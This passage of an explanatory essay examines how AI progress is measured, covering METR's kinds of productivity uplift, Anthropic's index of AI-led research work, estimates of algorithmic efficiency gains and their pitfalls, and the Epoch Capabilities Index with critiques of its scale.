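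Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks. In practice, they do more of whatever AI has made cheap. METR (2026) therefore separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose to do once they have it. Uplift in value is the increase in what their work is worth, after they have rearranged their time. Under some simplifying assumptions,

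uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

METR's example is an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and another four writing four pull requests. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes eight in the same four hours. The old day's work would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

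The gaps widen as the speed-up grows. If the programmer whose coding became five times faster spends 40% of the day coding both before and after the speed-up, uplift on old tasks is 1.47, by Amdahl's law. Uplift on new tasks is 0.6 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6. If value depends on code and other work in proportion to the time originally spent on each, it grows by a factor of 5^0.4, or 1.9.

METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Such tasks seem to be common. In a survey that METR cites, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Time saved on this work overstates the value gained, since people had judged that it wasn't worth the time it took without AI.

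Estimates of AI's speedup can be too high even when tasks are sorted into categories, because people may use AI for only some of the work in a category. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about five times faster. The gain is then roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or 17%. But a translator may ask Claude to translate only the easy paragraphs. If so, the fivefold figure is correct for those paragraphs and far too high for the rest of the category.

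The ordering of the three uplifts also depends on people knowing where AI helps them, and on average the developers in the 2025 trial didn't know. Someone who enjoys using an AI tool and wrongly believes it saves time could shift towards tasks where it helps least, and METR accepts that the ordering could then reverse.

The same reasoning can turn a count of code into an estimate of uplift. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer to estimate the uplift to its research. He assumed that staff used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In his simplest model, uplift is the growth factor in code raised to the power of the share of time once spent coding, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83. He also tried models that varied how easily extra code can substitute for other work, and most gave similar results.

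The exception is a strict bottleneck, where every line of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if writing code took no time, staff could then do only twice as much of the other work, and so use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that either the bottleneck isn't strict, or some of the new code is unnecessary or has little value.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. By a rough central estimate, developers in the 2025 trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

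When AI makes researchers faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power held fixed, making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. This could explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the effect of AI on its overall progress was well short of a doubling. The exponents are uncertain, and different ones would change the answer considerably.

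### Rating how much of the work AI did

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude either leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work.

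The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody uses AI for the task. At levels 1 and 2, AI is occasionally convenient or gives meaningful help, but a person does most of the work. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, AI works with little or no human involvement, and Anthropic found no work at this level.

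Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic used a much longer list of tasks. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

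Using a separate model doesn't make the rating independent, since two versions of Claude may make the same mistakes. A model that relies on written records might also give AI too much credit, because AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, while a researcher's decision in a corridor may leave no record. People could check for this by rating a sample of the tasks themselves. Outsiders would find it harder, because Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence even from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

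The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the line between levels 3 and 4 falls. If many tasks in February needed slightly too much direction to count as level 4, a modest improvement could have moved all of them across the line. The levels are ordinal, so the index shows that more work has crossed the line but not how much better Claude has become.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. It would be 26% in all three of the following cases, which assume for simplicity that its percentages are shares of the time the work took before AI. If the 26% of work that Claude leads became five times faster and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup factor of 1/(0.74 + 0.052), or 1.26. If the 64% of work at level 3 also became 1.5 times faster, the factor would be 1.73. If Claude's tasks took as long as before because staff spent the saved time checking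 its work, the factor would be 1.

The real percentages are harder to interpret because the tasks come from a month when staff already used AI heavily. Some may be tasks that nobody would have done in 2021. A company could raise its index by giving Claude more of these tasks, without getting any more of its original research done.

The index is better evidence of what people at Anthropic still do. A change from level 3 to level 4 means that staff have stopped directing each step and mostly supervise, which affects how well they understand the systems they are building. The absence of level 5 also limits speed, because supervision takes time. If checking and approving a task takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand did, the task can become at most ten times faster, however quickly Claude works.

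## Measuring the efficiency of AI algorithms

Making AI researchers faster adds to AI software progress only if the systems they build improve. The usual measure of that improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function of compute. If method A reaches some level of performance with compute C, and method A′ reaches the same level with C/f(C), the compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A is f(C). For example, if A needs 10^24 FLOP and A′ needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4.

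Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to match a model built with the new one. If developers spend P operations on A′, then P = C/f(C), so the effective compute is

C = P × f(C).

If the efficiency gain is 4 at every scale, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Growth rates multiply in the same way. If companies quadruple their training compute each year and their methods also become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold per year.

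Most estimates use a single number for f, which assumes that the gain is the same at every C. To see when this is true, suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so that S = k ln C + b for method A and S = k′ ln C + b′ for method A′. The two methods perform equally well when

k ln C + b = k′ ln(C/f) + b′, which gives ln f = [(k′ − k) ln C + b′ − b] / k′.

If k′ = k, then f = e^((b′ − b)/k) at every scale, and the two methods appear as parallel lines on a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with C, so no single number describes it.

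The size of the gain can also depend on the direction of the comparison. In a 2024 blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho points out that people often confuse the extra compute that 2020's methods would need to match 2024's with the compute that 2024's methods save in matching 2020's. Suppose that the new method reduces the compute needed to match an old model trained with C FLOP by a factor of f(C) = 10 × √(C/10^20). It can then match an old model that used 10^20 FLOP with only 10^19, a gain of 10. But if developers spend 10^20 FLOP on the new method, the old one would need 10^22 to match it, a gain of 100.

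### Finding cheaper models with the same performance

Researchers can estimate the gain by tracking how much compute models need to reach a fixed level of performance. They find the first model that reached that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before it. They plot the logarithm of compute against release date for these models and fit a straight line. The slope gives the annual rate at which the compute needed falls.

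Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of this kind in 2020, using AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hernandez and Brown rebuilt later open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 15 months.

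A different target might have given a very different result. Ho's blog post cites later work on image recognition in which the halving time varied about tenfold depending on the level of performance chosen.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with language models. The researchers gave each model a single capability score, fitted from its results on many benchmarks. They then looked within narrow bands of that score for models that needed less compute. In the band from 1.3 to 1.6, the compute needed fell 300-fold a year. In the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which overlaps two thirds of the first, it fell 10-fold a year. Across ten bands, the estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. Each band held only 6 to 12 models, and the trend line could be fitted to as few as three of them, so the researchers used these results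 only as a check on their main method.

Models released close together can produce absurd rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute falls by a factor r in m months, the annual rate is

r^(12/m).

With r = 5 and m = 1, the annual rate is 5^12, or about 244 million times a year. The same fivefold saving over two years would be only 2.2 times a year. Overestimating r by a factor of 2 makes the annual rate 4,096 times too high when the models are a month apart, but only 1.4 times too high when they are two years apart. This matters because companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

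Ho and Denain's team mentions this pair as a warning about the method. Different companies built the two models, and OpenAI may already have had more efficient methods when Grok 4 came out. The comparison would then measure the difference between the two companies and give almost no information about how fast either was improving.

### Fitting compute, time and performance together

Researchers can use more of the data by fitting a statistical model to many AI models at once. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues did this for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and started from a known formula for how loss falls as models grow:

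L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data.

The researchers then replaced N with N × e^(at) and D with D × e^(dt), where t is time in years. In other words, they assumed that better methods act like a steady growth in the size of the model and its data, even when the true sizes stay the same. Effective model size doubles in T_N = ln 2 / a years and effective data in T_D = ln 2 / d years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates add up, and the doubling time for effective compute is

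T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The paper's actual estimate of the doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, effective compute grows about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Other writers have often quoted this figure, but nobody had observed a gain that large. Ho and Besiroglu's team found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and warned that some inventions might help only at large scale.

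In 2025 Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from software more carefully. They assumed that a model's capability score is S = k ln F + b, where F is its training compute and b is the quality of its software. They first estimated k from families of models that share the same methods and data, since any difference in capability within a family should come from compute. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. They then used this k to calculate b for each leading model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual gain is therefore

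e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9, or about 6.

Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect. The same annual rise in b would give a gain of 4.4 times a year if k were 0.20, and 11.9 times if k were 0.12. The researchers don't know why LLaMA 3.1 had such a low k. They trust its result less than the other results, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

They also tried estimating k from all the models together, which gave 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7 times a year. This k is probably too high. Newer models have both more compute and better software, so drawing a line through all of them attributes some of the effect of software to compute.

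Parker Whitfill has raised a related objection to the 2024 paper. In the paper's statistical model, software quality depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a score. A small laboratory scores 40, and a laboratory with ten times the compute scores 55 because its better software adds another 5. A researcher who assumes that the two laboratories have equally good software will conclude that ten times the compute adds 15 points.

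If the small laboratory gains 10 points over the next year without using more compute, its software has become 10 times as efficient, but the researcher will calculate a gain of 10^(10/15), or about 4.6 times. If the small laboratory had the better software instead, the scores would be 45 and 50. The researcher would then think that ten times the compute added only 5 points, and would overestimate the gain as 10^(10/5), or 100 times.

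In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and writes that it could mean the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. The 2025 method is less vulnerable to the objection because it estimates k within model families that share the same software, but it still compares different companies' models to find the annual rise in b.

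The post lists two other estimates from 2025. Scher looked for cheaper models with the same performance, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a statistical model. The table compares these with the estimates above. Each rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls in a year.

| Source | Method | Annual rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images, 2012–2019) | Cheaper models | 1.7 | not given |
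| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheaper models | 16 | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | k from model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Single regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Cheaper models | 10 | 2 to 400 |

The intervals differ in kind. Scher's is an 80% interval around an overall guess of 20, while the range of 2 to 400 comes from the bands described above. The interval for the 2024 paper comes from Ho's post, and he calculated it with updated data. The central estimate stayed the same, but the top of the interval rose from about 6 to 64. The last three rows come from one team using one collection of models, so much of the disagreement must come from the choice of method.

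### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, with older ones. Changing where the network rescales its internal values made training 1.87 times as efficient. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order improved it by a factor of 1.44. None of the changes they tested doubled efficiency, and some made almost no difference.

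The individual gains also didn't multiply together. The researchers compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the gains gives a factor of 21.7, but at this small scale the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. The researchers suggest that components work best with others of their own era. If so, replacing one component at a time would exaggerate the importance of each.

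Some inventions were too hard to test, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They used a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor is then 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

The researchers next trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, and found that the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. After they subtracted the loss that no model can avoid, the LSTM's loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 and the Transformer's to C^−0.093. To match a Transformer trained with compute P, an LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to

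P^(0.093/0.067) = P^1.39.

Dividing by P shows that the gain grows as P^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large. A Transformer with several older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, so the tested improvements since 2017 barely changed how performance scales.

The value of a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data also depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 a team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow equally fast. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the newer rule's advantage grows as models get larger.

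Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that followed Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 from changing to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 from everything else.

Because the gains multiply, each one's share must be calculated with logarithms. The two changes that depend on scale account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360), or 88%, of the gain the researchers reconstructed. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold from all these inventions, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

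The estimate for the Chinchilla rule assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. For many models, nobody outside the company that developed them knows which rule the developers used.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for each piece of text, stays constant at two times.

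If the gain over the LSTM starts at 1,000, it will be 1,630 after one year and about 11,500 after five, even if nobody invents anything. The models will be using the same methods at scales where LSTMs fall further behind. An estimate of "three times a year" may therefore include progress that would stop if companies stopped increasing their training compute. This also affects estimates of the returns to software research, because researchers making them usually attribute software gains to research work or to experiments.

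However, the figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, then extrapolated across more than four orders of magnitude of compute. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Ho's post describes an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and found a gain of more than 20,000.

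If the true figure is 485, the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues studied leave a factor of 45 unexplained, which could come from better data or from inventions they missed. If it is 35,860, those inventions more than account for the older estimate of 22,000. The paper therefore can't confirm or refute that estimate. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if developers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers.

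The evidence that gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for the total gain, because the gap between the two designs widened with scale in the experiments. The 2024 paper had also tested statistical models in which the exponents changed over time. These models predicted new data about as well as the version with constant gains, so a collection of published results probably can't show whether gains depend on scale.

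### Data and distillation in the accounts

All these estimates attribute to software any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, including improvements from new training algorithms and from better collections of text. The 2024 paper's statistical model couldn't distinguish these two sources, even though one of its terms is called data efficiency. A model might need less data because it learns more from each page or because somebody has removed the useless pages.

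Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the gain. He objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", because forecasters may then think that researchers keep discovering better algorithms. Companies have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by AI models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well, and they spend heavily on data. Suppose a company pays experts to write 100,000 worked solutions, and its next model reaches the same maths score with half the compute. A measure that counts only compute would show a twofold gain in efficiency and leave out what the company paid the experts. Millidge accepts that algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025, through changes to model designs and optimisers and the success of reinforcement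 learning, in which models learn by trial and error. He adds that reinforcement learning worked partly because better data had already made the models good enough to learn from it.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the roles of data and algorithms directly. Patel and Han collected a public recipe for building models and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, the newer text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency (1.51-fold a year), and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year).

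When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and text with the 2025 recipe and text, they found a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two separate gains multiplied, the total would be about 44-fold. Gundlach's team got a similar result when they combined several components. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding an effect for data to an effect for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But gains can add up in benchmark scores without multiplying when converted into compute.

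The experiment separates the effects of data and algorithms better than a comparison of published models does, because the researchers controlled both, but it reveals less about the largest models. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less in those models, because a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also point out that many changes to model design were meant to keep very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment would show little or no benefit from such changes.

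The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in everyday English, so the legal opinions and code may have helped very little. On a programming test, the Pile might have looked like an improvement.

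Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a different accounting problem. Ho's post gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used only 3% of its training compute. If the larger model took 100 units of compute to train, DistilBERT took 3, an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency. But nobody could have made DistilBERT without the larger model, and training both took 103 units.

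The right figure depends on the question. A company that already has the large model can make another one almost as good for 3 units. Someone forecasting the best model that companies could train with 100 units should ignore that saving, because copying a large model doesn't by itself produce a better one.

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason and found a gain of about 6 times a year. Including them lowered the estimate to about 5, so distillation doesn't seem to explain the paper's high rates. The comparison is imperfect, though, because companies often don't disclose whether they have distilled a model or how much AI-written text they have used.

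### The case for "several times a year"

In his Epoch AI post, Ho defends the claim that software efficiency improves several times over each year. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. This estimate is meant to include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Most of the estimates in the table capture these stages poorly, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for them. He and a co-author estimated elsewhere that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some maths and science benchmarks. That was a single jump, and there is too little public data to turn such jumps into a reliable annual rate.

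Ho mainly argues that different methods all allow for rapid progress, which he doubts is a coincidence. As a more direct comparison, he notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models. From that improvement and the way earlier GPT models' scores rose with compute, he calculates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

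Other figures are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three halving times: 8 months from the 2024 estimate; 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency grows about fourfold a year; and 7½ months from a study based on the prices of open models.

This agreement is some evidence that progress is fast, but it's weaker than it looks. Amodei's figure is a guess, and several of the other estimates draw on similar public data and have authors in common. They also all assume that any improvement not due to compute is due to software, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. For example, if developers tuned their models to the benchmarks, both main methods would overstate progress. Ho thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical, because models also get better at other tasks.

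A rate of 10 times a year would also be hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho doubts that changes in algorithms alone could achieve this, since the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale both contribute, but isn't sure that they add up to a million. Growing scale can't explain why models kept improving over a year in which, by his account, training compute grew little, so better data is a more likely reason for that improvement.

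The slower rates in the controlled experiments don't necessarily contradict Ho's guess. Patel and Han's 1.57 times a year is for small models trained on public data without post-training, while Ho is trying to estimate the progress of leading companies from all sources except compute. "Several times a year" is a reasonable summary of the evidence on how quickly leading models improve relative to the compute they use. It would be a poor estimate of how much new algorithms alone help a developer with a small, fixed budget. In Patel and Han's experiment, that gain was only 24% a year.

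## Combining benchmarks into one capability score

Estimates of efficiency rely on benchmarks to compare models' performance, but a single benchmark is useful only for a while, because it can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or near 100%. Ho et al. (2025) point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Two later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

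The lower limit can be above 0% and the upper limit below 100%. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test will average 25%, and a model that knows everything will lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong. As models approach the upper limit, the graph of the best score flattens, even if they are improving as fast as ever. This is called saturation, and most benchmarks reach it within months or years of release.

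### Putting different tests on one scale

A capability index, such as the one Ho and colleagues used to estimate efficiency gains, reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date using the method from the 2025 paper. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

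C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

If s is the score as a fraction, solving for capability gives

C − D = ln[s / (1 − s)] / α.

Suppose α = 1. A score of 27% then becomes ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, while 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes about +2. The rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and the rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Going from 88% to 95% counts as almost another unit, although it adds only 7 percentage points.

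Two benchmarks can be placed on one scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, which puts B 2 units above A. B also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above B. If model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, C is 1 unit above its difficulty. C is therefore 4 units above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

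Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and found that changing this rule made little difference.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale and 150 on Epoch's public index, which uses a different zero and unit. Because the zero is arbitrary, an index score of 150 does not mean that a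 model is 20% more capable than one with a score of 125.

Differences between scores are easier to interpret. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the paper's scale, 1.05 units below GPT-5, and o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway between them. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

One number can't describe everything a model does. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues accept that a single score is a simplification, but argue that its rankings broadly match users' experience of the models and that it predicts another measure, the time horizon, fairly well.

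### Are the steps equal?

Critics of the index accept that it ranks models reasonably well, but doubt that it is an interval scale. The formula's assumed curve determines how much capability each percentage point represents, and other S-shaped curves could fit the benchmark scores about as well. The increase in capability from 50% to 88% is twice the increase from 27% to 50% with the logistic curve, 1.9 times as large with a curve based on the normal distribution, and 1.4 times as large with the complementary log-log, an asymmetric curve that statisticians also use.

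Changing the curve probably wouldn't change the graph much. Even replacing each index score with the model's rank leaves a similar graph, since the correlation between the two is about 0.97. But ranks are a bad measure of progress, because a company could release a hundred slightly different models instead of one, and the best rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one. So a graph can look convincing even when the steps on its scale have no fixed meaning.

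We could give the unit a meaning if every benchmark had the same slope. The odds of a correct answer, s/(1 − s), equal e^(α(C − D)), so one more unit of capability multiplies the odds by e^α. If α were 1 on every benchmark, a unit would always multiply the odds by about 2.7. In practice the slopes differ, so the same unit might multiply the odds by 2 on one benchmark and by 5 on another. Even if the slopes were equal, the unit would only measure success at answering benchmark questions, not the ability behind the answers.

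This matters most for the dispute over whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, reaching a rate of about 15 points a year. A real acceleration is plausible because the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

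Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and they mostly tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks at which reasoning models do best. Adding these benchmarks tilts the index towards the strengths of the newest models, so their scores can pull ahead without any change in what the models can do.

The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Suppose models' capability starts equal to the benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year. A year's progress then raises the score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 88% on one with a slope of 2. Anyone who assumed a slope of 1 for both would conclude that progress had doubled.

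The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for this. But the correction assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve once it has been shifted and stretched. The fitting procedure also penalises extreme values, which makes the slopes more alike. One critic found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty. If the second figure is right, the index exaggerates recent gains by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. That could explain only part of a 90% acceleration, though the tilt towards reasoning might explain the rest.

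Epoch AI checked its result against three other measures. METR's time horizons and an index made only from maths benchmarks showed a similar acceleration, but WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, showed none. The two measures that agree aren't fully independent of Epoch AI's index. Only one of the maths benchmarks predates 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than the others'. The time horizons also combine a set of short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones may separate models more sharply. WeirdML avoids this problem because it is a single test, but that also makes it weak evidence about AI in general. The acceleration in maths and multi-step reasoning is probably real, though the factor of 1.9 may be too high, and the evidence that AI models began improving faster at everything is weaker.

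### Which claims survive a change of scale

Even if nobody knows the right scale, some claims are true on any reasonable one. The order of the models stays the same, and so does the time between two models, because it is measured in calendar time. If one company reaches a given score nine months after another, it is nine months behind whether that score is written as 150 or 2.65.

Exponential growth becomes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. For example, Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability score. If the score rises steadily by 0.55 units a year, the time horizon multiplies by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year. The same models' progress is a straight line on a graph of capability scores and a steep upward curve on a graph of time horizons. Changing the scale can also hide a gradual acceleration.

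An abrupt change of speed is more robust to the choice of scale. Suppose capability C rises by r₁ a year until it reaches C₀, and by r₂ a year from then on. If we replace C with a smooth, increasing function f(C), the slope just before the break becomes f′(C₀) × r₁ and the slope just after becomes f′(C₀) × r₂. As long as f′(C₀) isn't zero, it cancels, and the ratio of the second slope to the first is still r₂/r₁.

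This holds only at the break. The table shows a model series that gains 1 unit in the year before the break and 2 units in the year after it, on four scales that all rank the models in the same order.

| Scale | A year before | At the break | A year after | Ratio of the two years' gains | Ratio of slopes at the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| C² | 81 | 100 | 144 | 2.3 | 2 |
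| ln C | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.48 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2^C | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 6 | 2 |

Real data are too noisy for researchers to measure the slope at a single moment, so they compare trends over a year or more. The ratios between those trends therefore depend partly on the score's scale, and more so over longer periods.

An abrupt change of scale can also create a false break in the trend. When researchers join an easy set of tests to a hard one, a one-point gain may represent less improvement above the join than below it, in which case progress will seem to speed up when models reach that point. If the join caused the apparent acceleration, each company's models should speed up at the same score, even if some companies reached it a year later than others. An acceleration caused by better methods should instead begin when each company adopted them.

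### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most important recent use of a capability index is in METR's report of 5 November 2026 on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

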